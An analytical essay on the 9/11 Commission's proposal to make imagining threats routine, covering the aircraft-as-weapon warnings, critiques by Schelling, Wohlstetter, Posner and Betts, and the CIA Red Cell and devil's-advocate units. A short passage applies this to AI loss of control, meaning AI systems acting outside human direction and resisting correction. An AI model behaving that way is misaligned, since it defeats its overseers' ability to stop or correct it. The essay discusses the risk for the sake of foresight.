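# Making imagination routine: the 9/11 Commission's proposal and its use for unprecedented AI failures

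## What the 9/11 Commission said about imagination

The 9/11 Commission, formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, investigated how nineteen hijackers sent by al Qaeda, the Islamist organisation that Usama Bin Ladin led from Afghanistan, were able to kill nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The five Republican and five Democratic commissioners reported unanimously in July 2004, and Congress then reorganised American intelligence largely as they had proposed. Their best-remembered finding is that the government had failed to imagine the threat. At the report's release, the chairman, Thomas Kean, spoke of failures of policy, management and capability and, "above all, a failure of imagination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*.

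The commissioners responded to that diagnosis with the odd-sounding proposal that government should make imagining new threats routine. Officials and researchers have since tried to do so through crisis exercises, written scenarios, step-by-step analytic techniques and teams that play the adversary. People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed most of these methods because the failures that worry them most have no precedent.

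### Four kinds of failure

Chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's report, *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), sorts what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. On policy, the commissioners wrote that the government knew how to put individual terrorists on trial and how to use sanctions, reprisals or war against hostile states, but neither approach fitted the organisation it faced. On capabilities, they described agencies still equipped for the Cold War. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace, watched for threats from overseas, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was especially weak at taking security measures in advance. On management, they found that nobody was in charge of a case as it moved between agencies, and they compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending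 physician.

The 9/11 Commission wrote in its executive summary that "the most important failure was one of imagination," and added that leaders had not understood the gravity of the threat. The commissioners mostly meant that leaders lacked a sense of proportion. "Imagination" is hard to define and a little misleading here, since it suggests that nobody had thought of such an attack.

The Commission's evidence concerns how much attention and effort the government gave the threat. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and in the late 1990s the government put orders of magnitude more effort into containing Serbia than into countering al Qaeda. In 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement of the intelligence agencies, warned of terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street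 and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. The 1997 update had three sentences on Bin Ladin in six pages and did not mention al Qaeda. The agencies did not complete another estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, but it struggled to find about ten analysts, and the branch's chief started work on September 10.

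Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, was still asking on September 4, 2001 whether the government thought al Qaeda was "a big deal". Some officials saw the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every eighteen months or two years, while others saw it as something new and much worse, but nobody had made the two sides debate the question. When Clarke asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to imagine the day after an attack, even he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

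A failure of imagination in this sense is a failure to take a possible event seriously enough to analyse it, watch for it or prepare for it. It can happen even when somebody has thought of the event. Critics have disputed whether imagination is the right name for what went wrong, but the definition fits the case on which the commissioners based most of their argument.

### Aircraft as weapons

People had thought of using an aircraft as a weapon many times before 2001. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner and probably meant to blow it up above Paris, though they may have wanted to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the authorities in the Philippines that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies learned of an alleged plan by some Libyans to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.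 The following month the agencies circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an explosives-laden aircraft into a US city, which came from a source who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia. Nobody could corroborate either story. The 9/11 Commission recorded in its notes that an FAA security official thought the Libyan plan improbable, partly because the Libyans had no aircraft with the range. This objection assumes that the plotters would bring their own plane instead of hijacking one. The Commission also noted that the FAA closed the file a year later.

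Clarke had worried about aircraft since the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, when the Defense Department declined to contribute to an air defence plan and he tried to assemble one from the Treasury's resources. In 1998 he chaired a paper exercise meant to show how little protection Washington still had. In the scenario, terrorists took over a Learjet, a small business jet, on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in the capital. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do about it. The Pentagon officials said they could scramble aircraft from Langley Air Force Base but would have to go to the President for rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear resolution.

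The exercise imagined the threat very well. It exposed a gap over who may order a civilian aircraft shot down and how fast the order can travel, and the same gap appeared on the morning of September 11. According to the 9/11 Commission, authorisation to shoot reached NORAD's air defence sector 28 minutes after the last of the four hijacked planes had crashed. But nobody left the exercise with the job of closing the gap. The commissioners wrote that Clarke "did not, or could not" put the adequacy of air defences against suicide hijackers on the national policy agenda.

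The FAA came closer to anticipating the actual plot. On August 4, 1999, its civil aviation security intelligence office summarised what it knew about a possible hijacking by Bin Ladin's followers and set out a few principal scenarios, including a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts judged this unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue". They believed the hijackers' key goal would be to free Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", and other prisoners, which would require dialogue. They therefore considered a suicide hijacking "an option of last resort".

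The reasoning is sound if the premise is true. The premise had some support, because a December 1998 briefing for President Clinton had described a plan to hijack a plane and free Rahman. But it was still an assumption about what al Qaeda wanted from a hijacking, and nobody tested it. The 9/11 Commission noted that analysts could have helped clarify what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, and that the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios.

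NORAD's planners also thought of aircraft being used as weapons, and developed exercises against it. During early planning for one exercise, somebody proposed having a hijacked airliner from overseas crash into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the proposal as too unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. Keeping it might have helped less than one would hope, because the airliner came from abroad, like all the others in NORAD's planning. The planners assumed that this would give them time to identify the target and scramble interceptors, but the September 11 hijackers boarded domestic flights.

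Other foresight depended on the interests of particular people. In March 2000 a trial attorney in the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, wrote a 34-page memorandum on the law of shooting down an aircraft over the United States. He estimated that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy virtually any building in the world. Clarke told the commissioners that he knew of the danger more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings. Clancy, who wrote military thrillers, had ended a 1994 book with an airliner crashing into the Capitol. An official commission under Vice President Al Gore, set up to review aviation security after a 1996 airliner crash, consulted experts inside and outside government but did not mention suicide hijackings.

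The 9/11 Commission wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". Clarke said that a warning about it would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. That is a serious objection to any plan for more imagination, since no government can act on every threat that someone can imagine. The commissioners replied, in effect, that officials have to develop their scenarios in detail, test them, and then work out how to act on one. They believed that American intelligence already had a method for this.

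### The four steps

After Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers spent decades working out how to forestall a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commissioners talked to several leading practitioners and found four elements common to almost all their methods. Analysts think about how a surprise attack might come. They identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities. Where feasible, agencies collect intelligence on those indicators. Finally, the government adopts defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least measures that would trigger an earlier warning. Each step depends on the one before it, because analysts need a scenario to make sense of an indicator and collectors need to be told which signs to look for.

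By the late 1990s, the Counterterrorist Center was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, but its 30 to 40 analysts spent most of their time on intelligence collection issues. A 1992 study for Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, had recommended strengthening the national officer responsible for warning, but the 9/11 Commission heard that the measures languished under his successors. The commissioners then recorded what had not happened at each of the four steps.

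The Center did not analyse how terrorists might use a hijacked or explosives-laden aircraft as a weapon. In particular, it did not consider this from the enemy's side, although suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The commissioners believed that if it had, it would soon have seen that the plotters' main constraint was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. Terrorists had never found such a person before.

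The constraint would have suggested what to look for, such as possible terrorists taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The Center drew up no set of indicators for this method of attack.

With no indicators, the Center had nothing to request from collectors, and the officials who managed collection set no requirement. Some of the relevant information arrived in the summer of 2001 anyway. In July an FBI report from Arizona described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, was briefed on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on warning. Its importance is clear in hindsight, but people who had no scenario in which flying lessons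 mattered saw it as an item about one student.

Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts studied how to protect an aircraft from the inside, or what to do about one that terrorists already controlled. The many threat reports that mentioned aircraft went to the FAA, which reacted to specific, credible threats but did not address the wider question. The commissioners wrote later in the chapter that a serious look at suicide hijacking could have led to hardened cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, longer no-fly lists and a warning to crews that a hijacking might not go the way their training assumed.

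The Commission therefore concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It noted one important exception: analysts had applied them to al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The verdict concerns whether analysts used the four steps and does not endorse them. If nobody applied the steps to hijacked aircraft, September 11 is not evidence for or against them. The chapter also does not report how well they worked when analysts applied them to those weapons.

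The reconstruction also relies on hindsight, especially at the second step. Flight training stands out as an indicator to someone who knows about the attacks. An analyst in 1999 who gave equal care to aircraft, trucks, boats, tunnels, power grids and sports arenas would have had a long list of constraints and a longer list of signs, many of them usually innocent. The 9/11 Commission knew about this problem. It opened the chapter with the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark on Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", and in the executive summary the commissioners conceded that they could not know whether any step or series of steps would have defeated the plot. They could still show a narrower failing, which was that the warning system was not set up to notice flying lessons because nobody had given a reason to set it up that way.

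### What the text asks for

The 9/11 Commission's passage on making imagination routine is short, though it later became famous. The Commission observed that imagination "is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies" and called it crucial to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It added that this takes more than finding an expert who can picture aircraft as weapons. The Commission attached no formal recommendation to the sentence, but offered its list of what the Counterterrorist Center had not done as hints about how to proceed. In that list it named one technique, "red team" analysis, which it mentioned only in parentheses, once in the chapter, and explained as analysis from the enemy's perspective.

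Chapter 13 of the 9/11 Commission's report, *How to Do It?*, proposes a National Counterterrorism Center without mentioning red cells or alternative futures. A red cell is a small standing unit that imagines threats and argues against the prevailing assessment. Alternative futures are differing, internally consistent descriptions of how the world might develop, usually without probabilities. The commissioners wanted the center to lead strategic analysis, compare the enemy's capabilities with American defences, provide warning and set requirements for collection. These duties cover much of the four steps, but the proposal gives nobody the specific job of imagining threats.

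Neither idea originated with the Commission. The CIA had set up a unit called the Red Cell within days of the attacks, nearly three years before the Commission reported. Alternative futures came from scenario planning, which military strategists and companies had practised for decades and American intelligence had adopted before 2001. Congress did write red-team analysis into the intelligence reform act of December 2004.

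Later readers have tended to read more into the passage than it says, sometimes reasonably. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), written for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, interprets it as calling for red-team analysis, sets of indicators and the consideration of threats not seen before, and adds that such exercises must be combined with rigorous analysis and context. The original sentence does not include that condition, but the commissioners did write of testing scenarios as well as fleshing them out, and the FAA's mistaken premise about hostages shows why the condition matters.

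### Two tests, and the case of AI

The aircraft case suggests two tests for any method meant to make imagination routine. The first is whether the method raises a possibility that people would otherwise have missed or dismissed, and then leads to a decision about it. Clarke's Learjet exercise raised such a possibility but did not lead to a decision.

The other test is analytic discipline, which means stating likelihood, evidence and assumptions openly enough that other people can check a claim, score it and drop it. The FAA's analysts did better on this test than one might expect, because they gave both a judgement of likelihood and the reason for it. We can see where their reasoning went wrong only because they wrote it down. They needed a reader who would challenge it. The four steps are stronger on the first test than on the second. They direct attention to the most dangerous possibilities,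 but as the commissioners summarised them, they include no estimate of how likely a possibility is and no rule for when to drop a scenario. A service that followed them could end up with Clarke's hundreds of thousands of warnings, each with its own indicators.

American politicians now apply the Commission's diagnosis to artificial intelligence. Representative Elise Stefanik counted AI among the new threats in a July 2026 opening statement and said, "We cannot afford another failure of imagination" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House Intelligence Committee that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge", because the technology is advancing faster than institutions adapt and the most important data points come from private companies. The committee recommended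 action on the "black swan" risks of AI, meaning rare and consequential events that few people see coming. But it introduced them as existing risks that AI amplifies, especially terrorism. A failure of the AI systems themselves is less like anything the intelligence agencies have dealt with.

Three terms are central to discussing such failures. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions, reason through problems and produce computer code. An AI agent is a system built on such a model. It pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each step. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

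The four steps need changes to apply to loss of control. The Commission's red-team analysis starts from an enemy with a purpose, but in a loss of control there may be no enemy, only a system that its developers built for ordinary work. The Commission judged the leap to aircraft "not far-fetched" because al Qaeda had already used truck bombs and attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* with a boat. A catastrophic loss of control has no such precedents, and its first telltale signs would probably appear inside a private company, where no intelligence service has set a requirement to look for them.

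## The dispute over whether imagination was what failed

The case for blaming imagination is much older than the September 11 attacks. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made it in 1962 in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's history of how Japan surprised the United States in 1941. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints much of the foreword. Schelling wrote that U.S. officials were unusually expectant in 1941 but "just expected wrong", because they were so busy thinking through the obvious Japanese moves that they did not hedge against the one Japan made.

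Schelling thought that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and he described their reasoning as circular. A contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, so planners assume it is improbable and see no reason to consider it seriously. None of this reasoning uses evidence about the enemy. To break the circle, people have to study a strange possibility before they have decided that it deserves study, which is more or less what the 9/11 Commission wanted from a routine.

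The argument fits some of the Commission's cases better than others. The NORAD planners who rejected an airliner crashing into the Pentagon as too unrealistic were doing what Schelling described. The FAA's analysts, however, did consider a suicide hijacking but relied on a mistaken premise about it. More familiarity with the scenario would not have helped them unless somebody had also questioned that premise.

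Wohlstetter's own account instead emphasises the difficulty of telling signals from noise. She called a clue to an adversary's action or intention a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory signs around it noise. The Americans had plenty of information in 1941, and she suspected that the abundance made the signals harder to pick out. If she was right, a government that imagines more threats may only add to the noise. Richard Clarke likewise complained about the volume of warnings.

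Suppose, for illustration, that officials receive 100,000 warnings and only one is true. A careful screen that has a 90% chance of keeping the true warning, but also keeps 1% of the false ones, would leave about 1,000 false warnings. Officials would still have to find the true one among them, if it survived.

But Clarke was counting warnings, not methods of attack. A scenario can reduce the noise by helping analysts group reports that otherwise seem unrelated, and the FAA needed only a few principal scenarios to cover hijackings by Bin Ladin's followers. Wohlstetter herself wrote that a signal is especially hard to hear when people are listening for the wrong one. What people dismiss as noise depends on what they expect, so her account is compatible with Schelling's. The two differ more on what to do. Schelling wanted planners to allow for a wider range of contingencies, though he admitted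 that the planners who matter are very busy. Wohlstetter wanted governments to make their assumptions explicit and easier to revise, and to prepare a finer range of responses, so that they could act on an ambiguous sign without risking everything on it.

### Whether a government can act on what has never happened

In a 2004 review, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued that the Commission's narrative supported a bleaker conclusion than the one it drew, namely that it is almost impossible to act effectively against something that has not happened before. Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report* quotes the review at length. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner anywhere in the world since 1986. Months before the attacks, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency wrote of aircraft hijacking and bombing, "We have pretty much nailed this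 thing." In those circumstances, Posner wrote, people would have resented the cost of tighter security and the queues at airports, and would have thought that anyone who proposed costly measures against suicide pilots belonged in an asylum.

He was probably right about expensive measures. But an FAA office and a Justice Department attorney put the danger in writing, and the Commission recorded no sign that anybody thought them mad. Some precautions were also cheap, such as telling crews that hijackers might not want to negotiate. The passengers and crew of United Flight 93 knew that hijackers had crashed other planes that morning, and, as SKMurphy points out, they did the opposite of the standard advice on hijackings. Knowing what to expect was enough to change what they did. A memorandum a year earlier might not have had the same effect, because there had been no crashes to make it believable.

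Posner's objection is stronger for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Aviation officials could at least have adapted what they knew from decades of ordinary hijackings, and some obvious precautions against losing control of AI, such as delaying a model, are expensive.

Posner developed the argument in *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, a book that Martin Petersen (2017) recommended to younger intelligence officers in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*. Posner argued that surprise attacks tend to succeed when success looks unlikely and the attacker looks weak, because the victim then discounts the danger. Posner also found that victims usually had good reason to expect the main danger elsewhere, had been lulled by false alarms, read warning signs to fit a preconception, and were in denial about the forms of attack hardest to defend against.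 Much of this is what the Commission meant by a failure of imagination. Posner mostly disputes that reform can cure it. In the newspaper article *Danger in ‘Fixing’ CIA*, Posner (2005) warned that people who expect intelligence to be repairable, like a broken watch, will spend too little on defences that do not depend on a warning, such as stocks of vaccine.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, had reached a similar conclusion a quarter of a century before the Commission. He argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major warning failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and much less from analysts who miss the relevant data. He also thought that reforms meant to prevent such failures fade over time. Measures to strengthen warning languished after the 1992 study for Robert Gates, and a routine for imagination could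 too. Betts considered the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and devil's advocacy (deliberately arguing against the prevailing view). He concluded that some demand more time than leaders have and others create new problems while solving old ones.

One of those problems is the harm false alarms do. Betts recorded in his notes that the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Because the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right. Betts also repeated a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war, and he told them they were wrong. He boasted that he had been mistaken only twice, but those two mistakes were about the world wars.

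The intelligence failure over Iraq complicates the dispute further. American analysts judged in 2002 that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no large stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The official inquiry, according to Petersen, partly blamed a lack of imagination, even though the analysts had believed in a danger that was largely absent. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case for the CIA, thought they had overlearned the lesson of 1991, when Iraq's programmes turned out to be further along than anyone had supposed. He concluded that better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their judgement. If a lack of imagination explains both the threat that officials missed and the one they exaggerated, a government cannot use it to decide whether to worry more or less about the next one. For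 that, analysts have to say how likely they think the threat is and on what evidence.

### Organisations and what they notice

Other critics accept that officials knew about the threat and place the failure in the agencies. Amy Zegart (2005), in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, presented evidence that policymakers were well aware of terrorism and knew that intelligence needed to change. Several commissions had urged reforms before 2001. Zegart blamed the failure to carry them out on the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long disputed her idea of an adaptation failure in an exchange with her, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006). But if Zegart is right, the Commission's proposal to make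 imagination routine depends on the same agencies that could not adopt earlier reforms.

Rovner and Long (2005) also criticised the Commission, objecting in *The Perils of Shallow Theory* that its proposals did not follow from a worked-out theory of why intelligence fails. Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, praised the Commission's history of the plot in his review essay on the report, but complained that the recommendations were not based on that history. He added that the report's discussion of the four failures did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

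This criticism is hard to answer where imagination is concerned. The Commission's main proposals were to bring counterterrorism together in one center and the intelligence agencies under one director. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, pointed out in The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* that the idea of such a director predated the attacks by years, so the investigation cannot have produced it. He also noted that people who want agencies to work more closely together often also want them to avoid groupthink, and that the Commission had not carefully analysed how to do both. Israel's inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973 had recommended the opposite kind of reorganisation, with less centralisation and more competing views, as Posner observed.

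Pillar's own explanation is close to Wohlstetter's. He attributed the best-known lapses before September 11, the delays in putting names on watch lists, to officers who did not use existing procedures diligently enough or were swamped by noise. In December 2009, after the reorganisation, a man tried to bomb an airliner bound for Detroit, and critics again complained about unconnected dots, this time blaming the offices that the Commission had proposed. This near miss shows that reorganising the agencies had not ended lapses of this kind, though it does not show that the reform achieved nothing.

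Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, kept the word "imagination" but located the problem in the labels and routines people use at work. In *The Role of Imagination in the Organizing of Knowledge* (2006), he observed that even Clarke's Learjet exercise involved an aircraft carrying explosives; Clarke had not thought of the aircraft itself as the explosive. In the Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, a colleague explained Weick's view using Weick's phrase "believing is seeing". People notice what their categories and capacities have prepared them to notice, and leaders may not really see a weak signal if their organisation has no way of responding to it.

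Weick's view reverses the usual order, in which people first imagine a threat, then notice the signs and finally respond. NORAD could intercept aircraft coming from abroad, and the hijacked airliners in its planning came from abroad. The 9/11 Commission similarly wrote that agencies sometimes match their capabilities to their mission "by defining away the hardest part of their job". On Weick's view, giving an agency a new way to respond may do more to help it imagine threats than asking it to imagine them.

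Weick's example of good practice was the control room of a nuclear power plant. He told Diane Coutu, an editor at the Harvard Business Review, that operators there pay close attention to small unexpected events, such as an automatic system not responding as it should, because these may be early signs of something worse. But the operators know in some detail how a plant behaves when it is working normally, and counterterrorism analysts had no such baseline in 2001, when almost everyone who took flying lessons was harmless.

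### Not imagining, not weighting, not acting

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "imagination" for three different failures. People may not think of an event, may think of it but not take it seriously, or may take it seriously but not act. The attacks of September 11 involved all three failures, and each needs a different remedy.

The Gore Commission's silence on suicide hijackings is the best candidate for a plain failure to imagine. The remedy for that kind of failure is to bring in people who think differently from the experts, including people who play the attacker. How much of the disaster was a failure of imagination depends on how detailed a prediction one demands. Many people had imagined an aircraft hitting a building. The 9/11 Commission's chapter does not mention anyone who predicted that trained pilots would take over four domestic flights on one morning, and no government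 could expect such an exact prediction.

Further evidence concerns how much weight to give catastrophic terrorism. The 9/11 Commission quoted Paul Pillar, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who wrote several months before the attacks that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around catastrophic terrorism. He argued that such labels did not represent most of the terrorism the country was likely to face, or most of its costs. Pillar therefore had a stake in the later argument. He was right about frequency, since most terrorist attacks are small, but one rare attack can do more harm than all the common ones together, as happened that September. To settle a disagreement about such a claim, people need to state how likely they think the event is, how bad it would be and what they are assuming, and somebody has to make them argue it out; inventing more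 scenarios does not settle it. In *Limitations of Imagination*, a witness from the Brookings Institution similarly told Congress that he welcomed more creativity, but that good intelligence work also depends on judgement, common sense and a proper allocation of resources.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, believed the failure was one of action. According to Petersen's summary of his account, Tenet wrote eight personal letters to Presidents Clinton and Bush from 1998 onwards to warn them about terrorism, but did not get the legal authorities he thought he needed until six days after the attacks. The Commission partly disagreed. It accepted that both presidents knew Bin Ladin was dangerous, but doubted that they understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Where the failure is one of action, as after Clarke's Learjet exercise, the remedy is to give a named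 person the job, the authority and the money. Officials also need to decide in advance what they will do on incomplete evidence. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that military planners who count on an unmistakable warning have a false sense of security.

Hindsight makes it difficult to tell these failures apart. Once an event has happened, every earlier mention of it looks like a warning that somebody ignored, so failing to give weight to one speculation among thousands looks like refusing to act. Wohlstetter noticed that in most accounts of Pearl Harbor the memory of the noise had faded first, which left the true signals unnaturally clear. Successful warnings also tend to disappear from the record. One scholar quoted by Betts pointed out that if analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because he has lost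 surprise, the prediction looks false. Historians can therefore collect the failures but have no good way to count how often the same habits of mind served a government well.

Hindsight also makes the remedies look more reliable than they are. Clarke admitted to the 9/11 Commission that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had acted on it at once. Tenet thought that catching the two hijackers the CIA had failed to watch-list and properly following up Moussaoui's arrest would have delayed the plot but not stopped it, because al Qaeda would have replaced its men.

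What people wrote beforehand is the evidence least distorted by hindsight. We can say with some confidence that the FAA's analysts erred in how they weighed the possibilities, because we have their paper from August 1999. For most of the officials in the Commission's account, we have only what they remembered afterwards.

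## Red cells and other units set up to disagree

Around midnight on September 12, 2001, George Tenet called two senior colleagues to his office at the CIA and asked for a group of contrarians who would tell him things others did not and make senior officials uncomfortable. The next morning Jami Miscik, who helped run the agency's analysis, formed the Red Cell with two senior analysts, according to a history of the unit reprinted by the blog Isegoria. Few governments have gone as far in making it someone's job to imagine threats. The CIA has since released several of the unit's early papers, so outsiders can judge its work without relying on its members' memories.

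### How the Red Cell works

Tenet deliberately kept terrorism specialists out. The first members included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and a case officer, whose job was to recruit and run spies. Only one of them specialised in the Middle East. Micah Zenko said there were six or seven members at the launch of his book on red teams, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*. He defended leaving specialists out by pointing to a "tyranny of expertise", in which the people who know a subject in the most detail are the least likely to frame it another way or to expect a break with the past.

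The Red Cell chooses its own topics, and its members do not have to clear drafts with other offices. An ordinary CIA paper goes to every office with a stake in the subject, and the final version tends to be one they can all accept. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a conference call with students, Zenko said that what the unit writes is very different as a result. In return for this freedom, the papers carry a boxed notice on the first page that they are meant "to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment", so that nobody mistakes them for the agency's official view.

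The Red Cell's papers are two or three pages long and go to very senior officials. CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries told Zenko that they loved them. That suggests they read the papers, but not that they acted on them. Philip Mudd, then deputy director for analysis at the Counterterrorist Center, recalled that he did not object to what the Red Cell wrote but would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The CIA has tried to time the papers to the president's schedule and to coming diplomatic meetings, because busy White House officials will not read about problems they are not working on.

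Some early papers, such as "The View from Usama's Cave", tried to reconstruct the enemy's thinking. The unit later did the same for Saddam Hussein in *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (CIA, 2003), written two months before the invasion of Iraq. The paper listed ways he might delay or derail an attack. He might "discover" some hidden weapons material and execute a plausible culprit, hide agents among the 17,000 or so Iraqis making the pilgrimage to Mecca, or announce that he had a nuclear weapon. The analysts called one option less likely than others and admitted that they had no evidence of Iraqi cooperation with North Korea. But they gave no likelihood or source for most of the list.

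They also assumed that Iraq had hidden chemical and biological weapons, and said Saddam had a "limited but real capability" to fire them at his neighbours. The CIA's *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* (2003), written on the eve of the war, makes the same assumption throughout. It considers whether he might send a double abroad and stay behind to launch a surprise attack. A unit created to challenge conventional wisdom thus repeated one of the most consequential mistaken beliefs of its day, and used its imagination only on Saddam's tactics. In papers that remain secret, it may have questioned whether Iraq had the weapons. But in these two, its members built careful scenarios on a premise they had not tested, as the FAA had done in 1999.

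The CIA's *Iraq* (2003), another Red Cell paper from that winter, holds up much better. It drew on the aftermath of earlier wars to warn that Iraqi units might surrender quickly and that victors are often unprepared for a sudden end to the fighting. It suggested letting ordinary soldiers surrender with dignity, partly so that some might serve the next government. Three months later the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army, and many of its former soldiers turned against them. The Red Cell had raised the right question in time, but there is no public sign that it influenced the decision.

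This paper was number 103 in a series that had been running for seventeen months. If the numbering began at one, the unit was producing about six reports a month, besides its special memoranda. Some reports will be dull when a unit writes that many. A memorandum from February 2010, which WikiLeaks published, considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. According to the memorandum, foreign governments might become less willing to help detain and transfer suspects. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared it to the musings of a Washington think tank.

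Little is public about the Red Cell today, and the CIA does not publish its size, its budget, or how many of its papers have led to a decision. In 2021 the unit was still operating, covered most regions and subjects, and had some analysts on temporary postings from other agencies. Robert Ovelman, who became its co-chief just after the attacks, drew lessons from it with two co-authors in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

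### Devil's advocates after 1973

The CIA had tried to make dissent part of its routine before it created the Red Cell. After Egypt and Syria surprised both Israel and the United States with their attack of October 1973, the agency's new director, William Colby, wrote to Henry Kissinger that "somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge". Colby had helped create the need for one when he dissolved the Office of National Estimates that year (Roman 2026, *Intelligence Analysis and the CIA*). The office's board had questioned every estimate before it went out, and one or more of its members had usually acted as devil's advocate.

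Colby's staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed current and former managers of analysis for it. Most of the managers disliked the idea. They thought that analysts should work out disagreements early, while drafting, and that a devil's advocate would drift towards extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act. One senior officer wondered what would happen after the advocate had made his case, and whether they would "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it". Mudd made much the same complaint about the Red Cell a quarter of a century later. The staff also noticed that, of the options they had drawn up, managers were most willing to accept those least likely to make a difference.

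In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who oversaw the staff, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would argue the dissenting case throughout the writing of a paper, but normally only if the paper was unusually important, its judgements were clearly controversial, or a mistake would do serious harm. The last condition is sensible for threats without precedent, because no one has to show first that the event is likely. No record shows that Colby made a decision on the proposal.

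The next year brought a very different exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, distrusted the CIA's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and wanted a competing analysis. Colby had put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. He and a committee of the board chose outside experts to form "B teams" with access to the same intelligence as the agency's own analysts. Two of the teams, on missile accuracy and air defences, worked with the CIA's analysts constructively and without publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader subject of Soviet objectives and produced a long attack on the agency's analysts. Somebody promptly leaked it to help the campaign against détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

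Pipes's team fairly accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do, but its own reasoning was at times worse. The historian Anne Cahn later pointed to a passage on systems for detecting submarines without sound. The team had found no sign that the Soviets had deployed one, thought this strange given how much the Soviets had spent, and suggested that they might already have done so, a claim that no evidence could have counted against. In 2005 the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction still recommended contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they must not simply take a harder line, as Team B had done.

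### The Israeli review unit

Israeli military intelligence did set up a permanent devil's advocate after 1973, a small review unit often called *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more reasonable". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division whose assessments the unit criticises, wrote in 2007 that it had experienced officers and sent its papers to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. Formally, at least, it had the access that Colby's critics had refused to grant.

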